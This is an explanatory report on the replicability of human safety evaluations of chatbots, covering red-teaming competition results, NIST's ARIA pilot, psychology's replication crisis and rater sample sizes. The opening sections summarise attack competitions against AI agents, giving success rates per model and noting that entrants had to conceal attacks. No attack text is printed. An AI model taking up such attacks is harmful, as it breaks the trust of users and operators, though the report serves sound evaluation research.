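Competitions provide the largest recent collections of human attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, entrants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, so a model was unlikely to score worse just because its attackers were more skilled.

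| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of tasks on which anyone succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Share of saved attacks that worked when the organisers replayed them | 2.5% | 45% |

All three measures put Claude Opus 4.5 far ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 17 times as high as Claude's by the first measure and less than three times as high by the second. The ranking of the weaker models is less certain. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate during the competition, but when the organisers replayed 2,679 saved attacks, two other models failed more often. Those attacks had all worked at least once, mostly on less resistant models, so the replay was not the same test as the competition.

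Dziemian and colleagues report that the ranking of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, which suggests that it was not mainly due to chance. But the same people took part throughout and could reuse what had worked, so the result cannot show what a different group of entrants would have found.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a roughly comparable competition with different tasks and older models. It also found that Anthropic's models were the most resistant, and it found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. These broad conclusions therefore held up across both competitions. The two are not fully independent, however, because Gray Swan AI ran both and some entrants may have taken part in both.

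The success rates from the two events are not comparable. One divides successes by sessions and the other by attempts, and only the later event made concealment a standard requirement. In the later event, entrants read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. An attempt that succeeded without the entrant noticing would therefore count as a failure. The organisers of the 2025 event also warn that one model's rate may be too high because the model was added late, when entrants had already had weeks of practice.

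### NIST's pilot and its two teams

The annotations above come from the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot, which was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the pilot's online red-team event in autumn 2024. The organisers then invited red teamers from among the 30 highest scorers to a conference, where they divided them into two teams to attack office software. This could have tested replication directly if both teams had attacked the same product under the same rules, but Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the teams' results. Even matching rates would have shown only what strong attackers achieve, because the organisers had picked the best performers.

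*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports risk scores from the pilot, based partly on 51 red teamers. The scores run from 0 (least risk) to 10 (most risk).

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

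The travel planner looked worse under attack than with scripted prompts, as one would expect, but the meal planner looked much better. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. The overall score is the highest of the three, so an extra round of testing could raise it but not lower it, as with extra attempts in a best-of-50 rate.

The red teamers also judged the applications more generously than the annotators who read their conversations. On all three applications, scores based on the red teamers' questionnaires were 0.4 to 1.3 points lower, where lower is better. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap does not reflect only a difference of opinion. NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models until they can express the uncertainty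 in the scores. That caution is sensible, but it means the pilot cannot show whether a ranking would replicate.

### Reproducing a failure and reproducing a rate

A laboratory needs only the saved conversation and access to the same model to reproduce a failure. One confirmed case proves that the model can behave that way, however many other tests find no failure. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because a developer who wants to find and fix problems does not need a valid failure rate.

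One replay is rarely enough to check a reported attack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed saved attacks on the models they had originally broken, many did not work again. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% of replays succeeded, so up to half failed. Luck explains part of this. If an attack works 10% of the time and ten people try it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed and record it. The next person to replay it will probably fail, even though the original report was true. With 30 replays, the chance of seeing the attack work at least once rises to 96%.

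If the replays still fail, the developer may have fixed the problem, or may only have trained the model to recognise that conversation. A laboratory can tell which by trying close variations of the conversation. Either way, a failed replay on the new version does not cast doubt on the original finding.

Reproducing a success rate requires a realistic margin of error and a new search by new people on an unchanged model, with the same goals, time limit, judge and method of counting. Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% for one group of tasks, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they seem to have treated every attempt as independent, although a few people supplied many of the successful ones. Bootstrapping whole entrants, with all their attempts, could give a more realistic margin than bootstrapping single attempts. If the rate changed greatly in samples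 that missed one or two of the best attackers, another competition could easily produce a different figure.

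## What does psychology's replication crisis teach, and where does the comparison fail?

When psychologists and other social scientists repeated published experiments on a large scale, only about a third to two thirds of the findings held up, and the effects were usually half their original size or smaller. Small samples, flexible analysis, selective publication and weak measurement probably explain many of these failures, and all four also threaten human safety evaluations. But chatbots change faster than people do, and developers gain from different results than psychologists do, so some of psychology's remedies need adapting.

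### Four large projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Its 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, consulted the original authors, and publicly registered each plan before running the study. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result, which in psychology usually means a *statistically significant* one, a result that would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. If all 97 findings had been true and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have been significant too, but only 35 were.

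The strength of the original evidence best predicted whether a finding would replicate. Of the 32 findings with a p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04, close to the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers' experience made little difference. Half the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. One likely reason is that cognitive psychologists more often test the same person many times, which gives a more precise result.

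In *Many Labs 2* (2018), researchers repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of their 125 samples.

*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports replications of 21 experiments from those two journals. The supplement describes a two-stage design. The first stage had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original, and the second added enough participants to give a 90% chance of detecting one half as large. Nearly all the original authors approved the plans in advance, but one original team argued after seeing the new results that the replication had repeated the wrong comparison.

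The newest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in several fields, published between 2009 and 2018. The replication rate was 49%, both in psychology and overall.

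| | Findings repeated | Significant again, in the same direction | Typical effect, original and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 | 36% | Correlation of 0.40, then 0.20 |
| *Many Labs 2* | 28 | 54% | 0.60 standard deviations, then 0.15 |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 62% | Repeat about half the original |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers | 49% | Correlation of 0.25, then 0.10 |

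The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and 29% of papers passed when the original effect had to lie within the repeat's margin of error, but 75% passed when the researchers pooled the old and new evidence. Pooling is generous because the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The projects also repeated almost only positive results. Some of those were positive partly by luck, so the effects were likely to shrink somewhat when repeated, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

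The psychology experiments tested whether an effect exists, whereas a safety evaluation usually estimates a rate, such as the share of unsafe answers. The nearest equivalent to testing for an effect is testing whether one chatbot is safer than another, or whether a change made a chatbot safer.

### Small samples

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and small samples reduce it. Low power makes researchers miss true effects, and it also makes their positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 400 ideas, of which 100 are true, and 5% of the 300 false ideas produce a significant result by luck. That gives 15 false positives. With 35% power, the researchers also confirm 35 true ideas, so 35 of their 50 positive results, or 70%, are true. With 80% power they confirm 80 true ideas, and 80 of 95 positive results, or 84%, are true. As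 a formula, where *t* is the share of tested ideas that are true:

share of positive results that are true = (t × power) / (t × power + (1 − t) × false-positive rate)

If 25% of the tested effects are real, power is 35% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the share of positive results that are real is (0.25 × 0.35) / (0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.0875 / 0.125 = 0.70. The same calculation applies to a developer that tries many safety fixes and tests each on a small set of answers.

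Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. Suppose a fix lowers a chatbot's share of unsafe answers from 10% to 6%, and a laboratory compares 100 answers from before the fix with 100 from after. A drop must reach about 7.5 percentage points to be significant, which is nearly twice the true drop of 4. The laboratory will detect the improvement only about 18% of the time, and will overstate it whenever it does. A repeat would then look disappointing even though the fix works. Something similar seems to have happened in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, where Camerer and colleagues estimate that even the effects that were real were only 71% as large as first reported.

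### Flexible analysis

Researchers decide which participants to exclude, which outcome to count and which statistical test to use. If they choose after seeing the data, they can favour the options that give a positive result, often without noticing. Five independent tests of a false idea at the 5% significance level have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. Analyses of the same data overlap, so five of them would raise the chance of a false positive by less than this, but researchers often have many more than five options.

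Suppose that flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%. The 400 ideas would then produce 60 false positives, and at 35% power only 37% of the positive results would be true. If repeats detect 92% of true effects, the average power that Open Science Collaboration calculated, about 35% of the positive results would replicate. That is close to the observed 36%, whereas the same calculation with a 5% false-positive rate gives about 65%. The match doesn't prove that flexible analysis was the cause, because a smaller share of true ideas would also lower the predicted rate, and the 92% figure assumes that the original effect sizes were not exaggerated.

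*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) measured how much results depend on the analyst's choices. At least five new analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies, testing the original claim in whatever way they thought best. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. Only about a third of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Studies with larger samples did no better, which suggests that a safety laboratory cannot remove this kind of uncertainty by hiring more raters.

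Safety evaluators have similar freedom. In NIST's pilot, for example, the chatbots' rate of rule-breaking depends heavily on how evaluators count undecided answers. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) find that machine-learning researchers are tempted to search for a score that beats the previous best, just as psychologists are tempted to search for a significant result. Machine-learning researchers may filter their data after seeing which version improves the score, or tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

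### Selective publication

Even if every idea that psychologists tested had been true, they would have needed 97% power to get positive results in 97% of studies. Small studies rarely come close to that power, so many failures must have gone unpublished, or flexible analysis must have turned them into successes. Tyner and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond psychology, where about 90% of the 3,066 claims in 200 social science papers were significant.

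Selective publication makes exaggeration worse, because readers see the lucky results without the unlucky ones. Letting developers privately test many model versions on Arena can have the same effect. A developer could also run a safety evaluation with several rater pools and report only the most favourable result.

### Weak measurement

A noisy measure makes real effects harder to detect. According to Spearman's 1904 formula, noise in one of two variables multiplies the correlation between them by the square root of that variable's reliability. With a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.21, and a study needs about twice as many participants to detect it. Hullman and colleagues repeat the phrase "dead on arrival" to describe studies whose noise is large compared with any plausible effect.

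Critics of psychology worry mostly about random noise. According to Hullman and colleagues, critics of machine learning often worry about errors that affect some groups more than others. Human safety evaluations have both problems, because raters contradict their own earlier answers and a judge may misread one chatbot's style more often than another's.

### Test conversations are a sample too

A psychologist who tests 20 people usually wants to learn about people in general, so the statistics have to allow for how much people differ. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) simulated 20 experiments on the Stroop effect, the delay when people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each experiment had 20 new participants, who completed 200 trials each. Treating an experiment's 4,000 trials as interchangeable gave margins of error so narrow that most of the other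 experiments' results fell outside them. Allowing for differences between participants gave realistic margins.

Experimental materials need the same treatment. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers drew conclusions about words in general from the few they tested, while their statistics ignored the possibility that other words might give different results. Yarkoni argues that even now few psychologists account for such variation across stimuli, tasks or laboratories.

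Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, found the problem in a study of whether people answer fewer emails from senders whose names suggest they are Black. More than 250,000 people received the emails, but the study used only ten names. The original researchers had repeated their analysis, leaving out each name in turn. That can show whether a single name produced the result, but not how much the result would change with ten different names.

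Test conversations play the same part in a safety evaluation as the names did in the email study. Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot's answers to 25 prompts, and 10% of all the ratings are "unsafe". If the laboratory treats its 25,000 ratings as independent, it will calculate a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. But some prompts draw much worse answers than others. If the share of "unsafe" ratings has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts, the choice of prompts alone creates a margin of:

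1.96 × 20 / √25 = 7.8 percentage points

That margin is about 20 times as wide, and adding raters will not narrow it. A second laboratory that showed the same answers to new raters from the same pool would probably get close to 10% again and might think it had confirmed the narrow margin. A laboratory that wrote 25 new prompts could easily get 5% or 15%.

The right margin depends on the claim. Yarkoni asks what a repeat study could change without changing the research question. If a regulator requires a chatbot to handle 25 specified prompts safely, new prompts would make a different test, so the laboratory can ignore variation between prompts. If a developer claims that its chatbot gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, the prompts are only a sample, and the wider margin applies. Even that margin is valid only if the laboratory drew its prompts at random from a larger population. Prompts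 that a few researchers wrote quickly may differ from real conversations in ways that no formula can correct.

A comparison of two chatbots is more precise when both get the same prompts, because a difficult prompt usually lowers both scores. The result still depends partly on which prompts are chosen, since some may suit one chatbot better than the other.

Using more prompts also helps. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends using more pictures or other stimuli in brain-scanning studies. It also warns against showing everyone the stimuli in the same order, because researchers may then confuse the effect of the order with the effect of the stimuli. If every rater sees the most disturbing conversations last, a safety team cannot tell whether the ratings reflect dangerous answers or the raters' fatigue.

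### The evidence for psychology's remedies

*Preregistration* means publicly recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. It should make flexible analysis easier to spot, but there is little direct evidence that it makes findings more replicable. A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues seemed to provide such evidence. Four laboratories had used large samples, preregistration and open materials to discover 16 new effects, and they reported that 86% of their attempts to replicate these effects succeeded.

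The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. Among other problems, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, although the paper said they had. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way, so even a sound version could not have shown that these practices caused the high success rate. This is a caution for safety laboratories, because a public plan does little to prevent such problems unless somebody checks the published results against it.

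A *registered report* is a stronger form of preregistration. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), 125 journals adopted the format within four years. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

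This is the best evidence that a reform changed what psychologists publish. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or to repeat findings they already doubt, but a difference of 52 percentage points is hard to explain that way alone. The gap shows that journals published many more negative results, but it doesn't show that the positive ones were more likely to replicate.

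Multi-laboratory studies can estimate an effect precisely and show how much it varies from place to place. They also make it harder to dismiss a failed replication as one team's mistake. But all the laboratories normally follow one protocol, so a flaw in it affects every result. ReproHum's repeats of language-system evaluations show how informative even two laboratories can be when both follow the same instructions.

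*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that SCORE found original data available for only 24% of 600 papers. Other analysts obtained approximately the published result for 91% of papers when researchers had shared both data and code, but for only 38% when the analysts had to rebuild the data from public sources.

Researchers who share their files may be more careful to begin with, so sharing may not account for the whole effect. Recalculating a result from its original data checks the arithmetic but doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way. SCORE's researchers found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a safety laboratory should not assume that publishing its code makes its ratings replicable.

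Forecasting could help decide which evaluations to repeat first. Before the 21 *Nature* and *Science* experiments were repeated, researchers bet on the outcomes, and their market predicted 18 correctly. Predicting that every experiment would replicate would have been right 13 times. In SCORE, the best measures from two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time, while three automated systems were not consistently effective. A market of safety researchers might do equally well, but their knowledge of chatbots may not be as good a guide as psychologists' knowledge of experiments.

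All these projects mostly repeated work published before the reforms became widespread, and SCORE's sample ends in 2018. Newer findings may replicate more often.

### Where the comparison fails

In psychology's multi-laboratory studies, results varied little from place to place. In *Many Labs 2*, one of the 28 effects varied moderately between samples and eight varied slightly. *Kinds of Replication* reports that most of 68 effects from multi-laboratory studies varied little or not at all. However, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* found that *Many Labs 2* included little cultural variety and had low power to detect cultural differences, although a reanalysis did not substantially change the conclusions.

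Safety evaluators still need to account for differences between rater pools. A typical psychology experiment measures the difference between two conditions in the same sample. If people in one country rate both conditions higher by the same amount, that difference doesn't change. But stricter raters directly raise the share of a chatbot's answers judged unsafe. The psychology results are a better guide to comparisons between two chatbots rated by the same people. Even then, a small effect that is consistent across samples is weak evidence that a large one will be, because most of the effects that varied in *Many Labs 2* were among the largest.

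When a replication fails, a safety laboratory that has stored a chatbot's answers can separate a change in the raters from a change in the chatbot much more easily than a psychologist can separate a change in society from a mistake in the first experiment. Tyner and colleagues, for example, ask whether a modern repeat of a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or the current president. Either choice changes something about the original study, and nobody can rerun it on the public of 2009.

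But chatbots change quickly. A finding about human memory that was true in 2009 is probably still true, whereas a developer may replace a chatbot within months, so an accurate safety score can go out of date before anybody repeats the evaluation. If a new version gets a different score, the original score was not necessarily wrong. The method, rather than the score, needs to last. When two laboratories obtain the same score for one version, buyers and regulators have some reason to trust either laboratory's score for the next version.

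What counts as safe also depends partly on policy, whereas the extra time people take to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour does not. If a company decides in June that its chatbot may discuss medicine doses with adults, answers that counted as unsafe in May may now count as safe. The score will then improve even though neither the answers nor the raters' skill has changed. Two laboratories can expect to agree only if they use the same version of the standard.

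A small sample can miss a real effect. This is a risk for a psychologist, who usually needs a positive result to publish, but it helps a developer testing for harm, who usually hopes to find nothing. Suppose an update raises a chatbot's share of unsafe answers from 5% to 8%. A comparison of 100 answers from each version will fail to show a significant increase about six times in seven. The developer could then truthfully report that it found no significant change.

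Psychology uses the 5% threshold to guard against claims of effects that don't exist. When the claimed effect is harm from an update, the threshold protects the developer, because the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the update did harm. Hullman and colleagues warn against borrowing another field's methods without understanding their limits, and using the threshold without noticing this reversal would be an example. A better rule would make the developer state in advance the largest increase in unsafe answers it would accept. The developer could then claim the update was safe enough only if the margin of error ruled out a larger increase.

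Preregistration would still help, because a developer that had announced its prompts, raters and scoring rule could not quietly change them after a bad result. But outsiders can repeat a test of an unreleased chatbot only if the developer gives them access to the model or its saved answers, whereas a sceptical psychologist can usually recruit new participants and repeat a rival's experiment without permission.

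## How many raters and conversations are enough?

To estimate a chatbot's overall score, a laboratory should spread its ratings over many people and many conversations, and one rating per conversation can be enough. To learn how raters' opinions of a particular conversation differ, it needs dozens of raters for that conversation. A panel of three to five people who rate every conversation is too small for either purpose.

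### Three sources of error

Suppose that K raters each judge the same N conversations, and the system score is the share of all their ratings that are "unsafe". Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses tables of this kind by treating every entry as an overall average plus three amounts: one for the rater, one for the conversation, and a remainder that covers everything else, including slips and one person's particular reaction to one conversation. When the table has no gaps, Owen's formula for the variance of the average becomes:

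variance of system score = rater variance / K + item variance / N + remainder variance / (N × K)

Suppose that 20% of ratings are "unsafe", and that the unsafe rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across raters and 20 points across conversations. A yes-or-no rating that averages 20% has a total variance of 20 × 80 = 1,600 squared percentage points. Differences between raters account for 10² = 100 of this and differences between conversations for 20² = 400, which leaves 1,100.

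| Raters | Conversations | Variance from raters | From conversations | Remainder | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 200 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 points |

With five raters, collecting ten times as many conversations hardly makes the laboratory's score more precise. Differences in the raters' strictness alone leave an error of 10 / √5 = 4.5 points, however many conversations they read. With forty raters, that minimum falls to 1.6 points.

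Real raters may differ from one another more than those in the example, where conversations vary twice as much as raters. In the Google safety data, Homan and colleagues found almost as much variation between raters as between conversations (2.33 and 2.44 on their multiplicative scale).

K in this formula is the number of people in the study. In crowdwork, K can far exceed the number of ratings per conversation because each person sees only some of the conversations. Suppose the laboratory again buys 1,000 ratings of 200 conversations, five for each, but from 100 people who each judge ten conversations. The rater term falls from 100 / 5 = 20 to 100 / 100 = 1, and the standard error falls from 4.8 points to 2.0 at the same price per rating.

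This works only if the raters each contribute a similar number of ratings. If one of the 100 contributes half the ratings, Owen's general formula gives a rater term of about 25, as if the study had only four raters.

Bootstrapping individual ratings as if they were independent understates the uncertainty. For five raters and 200 conversations, it would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, when the true figure is 4.8. Owen's alternative randomly draws raters and conversations separately, then keeps the ratings that the drawn raters gave to the drawn conversations. In large datasets, the resulting margins of error are slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. No resampling method helps much with only five raters, because five are too few to show how much raters in general differ.

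If a laboratory can recruit only six qualified clinicians, the rater term in the example leaves an error of at least 4.1 points in any estimate for clinicians in general. The laboratory could instead make a narrower claim about what these six clinicians think. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on designing rating studies that use language models, likewise notes that if a researcher cares only about a specific set of raters, their individual leanings no longer count as error.

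### Why comparisons need fewer raters

Raters' strictness largely cancels out when the same people judge both chatbots, as with the search engines. The variance formula shows how much this can help.

Suppose two separate panels of five raters judge one chatbot each. Each panel's strictness adds a variance of 20 to its score, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 40 and a standard error of √40 = 6.3 points, before counting any other source of error. If one panel of five judges both chatbots instead, the error from the panel depends on how much the gap between the chatbots varies from rater to rater. If that gap has a standard deviation of 4 points, the panel contributes a standard error of 4 / √5 = 1.8 points.

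Differences between raters rarely cancel out completely when comparing chatbots. Some raters may dislike one chatbot's style, and stricter raters may find a larger difference between the chatbots. For example, if one rater finds twice as many unsafe answers from each chatbot as another rater does, the difference between the chatbots also doubles, though their order stays the same.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from 13 professional translators. Three of them rated each system's translation of every document. The researchers then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study preserved the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

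Having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document roughly doubled that probability for English to German, compared with assigning translations without restriction. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), an earlier translation study, also recommends using the same raters for all systems where possible.

Riley and colleagues also compared judging each document once with judging half as many documents twice. One rating on more documents gave more stable rankings in both language pairs. This may be because two English-to-Chinese raters often disagreed about which systems had done best on a single document (an average Kendall's tau of 0.29), but ranked the systems much more similarly over all the documents they shared (0.85). A safety laboratory should not assume that one rating per item will always be best, because the result concerns rankings rather than scores, and because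 the raters were professional translators with long practice in one method, who probably disagree less than crowdworkers judging safety.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of artificial speech in Indian languages, found that rankings settled before scores did. About 100 raters were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full results when there were seven systems, and about 200 when there were five. Five systems needed more raters because swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, whereas among seven it lowers it only to 0.96. The smaller samples were drawn from the full set of raters, so a new group would probably agree less well with the full results.

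### Simulating the trade-off

Few laboratories can afford to run the same evaluation with 5, 50 and 100 raters per item to see which works best, so researchers use simulations. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator that later studies adapted. It generates three sets of ratings from 0 to 1: one for simulated people, one for a model A that answers exactly as people do, and one for a model B whose answers are slightly off. A is better by design, so an adequate test should detect the difference. The simulator also mixes A's and B's answers to show what differences chance would produce if the models were equally good.

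A and B are models that rate items themselves, not chatbots whose answers people have judged. Their scores depend on how closely they match human ratings. The nearest equivalent in safety work is choosing between two automatic judges.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted this simulator to seven real datasets, most of them about toxic or abusive language. For each simulated item, they drew an average rating and a spread, then drew K ratings around that average. To make model B, they shifted each item's average by a random amount up to a set limit. They conclude that 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common measures, and that even with 1,000 items, a laboratory needs at least 25 ratings per item to compare models by their average error.

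The number of ratings needed rises steeply as the models become more alike. For a set of conversations labelled for abuse, 2,000 human ratings were enough when the shift could be as large as 0.2, but 10,000 were needed when the limit was 0.1, and 40,000 when it was 0.05. This roughly matches statistical theory, since halving a difference usually quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

Studies with these budgets can also miss a real difference. Homan, Korn and colleagues count a budget as sufficient when the average p-value over many simulated studies falls below 0.05. If the results are normally distributed, an average of exactly 0.05 means that about one study in four will miss the difference.

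In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to labels such as "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". For each item, their simulator draws the share of people who would choose each label. Model A uses the same shares, and model B mixes them with random ones, which make up 30% of the mix in the main results. In all five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

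### Why the best split depends on the measure

*Forest vs Tree* used simulated conversations based on the safety dataset DICES to find the fewest ratings a laboratory needs to compare models. Comparing them on how often they matched the most common human label took 1,000 conversations with one rating each. It took 500 ratings to compare them on how well they matched the full spread of opinion, with 80 people judging each of about six conversations.

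When models are scored on how often they match the most common human label, rating more conversations can be better than collecting more ratings of each. Suppose 70% of people would call an answer safe, while model A says "safe" 70% of the time and model B 60%. With one rating from people and one from each model, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B 54%. With 100 of each, the most common label is nearly always "safe" for people and both models, so A matches almost 100% of the time and B about 97%. The extra ratings hide much of B's error, and for the same money the laboratory has only a hundredth as many conversations in which to find it.

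When a study measures the spread of opinion, small panels are the problem. Suppose people are evenly divided over an answer, model A reproduces the even split, and model B splits 60% to 40%. With five ratings each from the people and the two models, chance alone puts A's share an average of 24.6 points from the human share, while B's averages 25.7 points away. More conversations will not remove this noise, because errors in either direction count as distance and so cannot cancel out. With 100 ratings from each, A averages 5.6 points away and B 10.5, so the difference between the models is easy to see.

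*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) turns this into a simple rule: studies need more items to measure majority labels and more raters to measure the range of opinion. The rule is reasonable, but the next simulation did not fully support it.

### Keeping track of who gave each rating

The earlier simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead drew samples from real ratings and kept track of who gave each one. Every rater in DICES judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could sample conversations and raters separately, as Owen recommends. This preserves the tendency of raters who are strict about one conversation to be strict about others. For comparison, they also drew a new set of raters for each conversation, which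 removes that pattern.

They made model B by randomly altering a fixed share of its responses. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant difference, with the number of conversations and the number of ratings per conversation in brackets.

| What the laboratory compares | Share altered | Raters tracked | Raters not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 30% | 5,000 (125 × 40) | 5,000 (125 × 40) |
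| Most common label | 20% | Not reached at 50,000 | 25,000 (1,250 × 20) |
| Spread of opinion | 30% | 1,000 (10 × 100) | 1,000 (25 × 40) |
| Spread of opinion | 20% | 2,500 (25 × 100) | 1,000 (about 12 × 80) |

With 30% of responses altered, accounting for which rater gave each rating did not change the number of ratings needed in either case, but it weakened the evidence. The p-value for the most common label rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With 20% altered, a laboratory that ignored its raters' identities might think that 25,000 ratings would be enough when even 50,000 would not. In a set of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for the most common label from 500 to 2,500.

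For the most common label, the best number of ratings per conversation was 40, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had suggested one. Tracking cannot explain the difference, because the untracked version also gave 40. The two studies generate ratings and errors differently, and apparently that matters as much as the choice of measure, so a laboratory should be wary of copying either number into its own plan.

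### What the simulations leave out

A model that gives random answers to 30% of questions is much worse than one that never does. Developers usually want to detect smaller differences. In DICES, when the share of random answers dropped from 30% to 20%, one of the two comparisons needed more ratings than the largest number tested. The claim that 1,000 ratings can suffice therefore holds for large differences and well-chosen measures.

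The simulated faults are also spread evenly over all conversations, whereas a real chatbot may be reliable on most subjects and dangerous on one. If that subject comes up in 5% of conversations, a random sample of ten will miss it about 60% of the time. A plan with ten conversations and 100 raters can therefore measure opinion about those conversations very well and still be a poor test of the chatbot.

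Pandita, Korn and colleagues say they could not afford to check their recommendations by collecting new ratings. Drawing repeatedly from DICES does not replace that check, because the simulated raters and conversations are copies of the originals. The published budgets also do not apply directly to people judging chatbots' answers. Homan, Korn and colleagues explain that their method could be adapted by dropping the human reference labels and simulating the ratings that each chatbot receives. Until someone does this with safety ratings, the variance formula is probably the better guide for a laboratory that wants a system score.

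### Spending 4,000 ratings

Suppose a laboratory can pay for 4,000 ratings. Suppose also that it has run a pilot in which every rater judged the same conversations, and that the pilot produced the variances used above: 100 for raters, 400 for conversations and 1,100 for the remainder.

A laboratory that wants to estimate the chatbot's overall unsafe rate might first consider having every rater judge every conversation. By the formula, the best combination is then about 32 raters and 125 conversations, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Using fewer raters would leave too much error from differences in how strict they are, and using fewer conversations would leave too much error from which ones were chosen.

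A laboratory can get a much more precise estimate by giving each rater different conversations. If 100 raters each judge 40 different conversations, the variance is 100/100 + 400/4,000 + 1,100/4,000 = 1.4, and the standard error is 1.2 points. But no two raters judge the same conversation, so the laboratory can't measure agreement. It can fix this with the same 4,000 ratings by collecting three on each of 200 conversations and one on each of 3,400 others, which leaves the standard error at 1.2 points.

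Suppose the laboratory wants to know which answers divide the public, perhaps to decide where it needs a clearer policy. One rating per conversation can't show disagreement. With 40 raters on each of 100 conversations, the 95% margin of error on the share who call a given answer unsafe is at most about 15 points, which is small enough to tell an even split from a 70% majority. With 100 raters per conversation, the margin would fall to about 10 points, but the same 4,000 ratings would cover only 40 conversations.

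| | To estimate the overall score | To map disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations** | 3,600 | 100 |
| **Raters** | 100, giving 40 ratings each | 40, each judging all 100 |
| **Ratings per conversation** | 1 for most, 3 for 200 of them | 40 |
| **Standard error of the overall score** | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
| **Margin for a single conversation** | Too wide to use | About 15 points at most |

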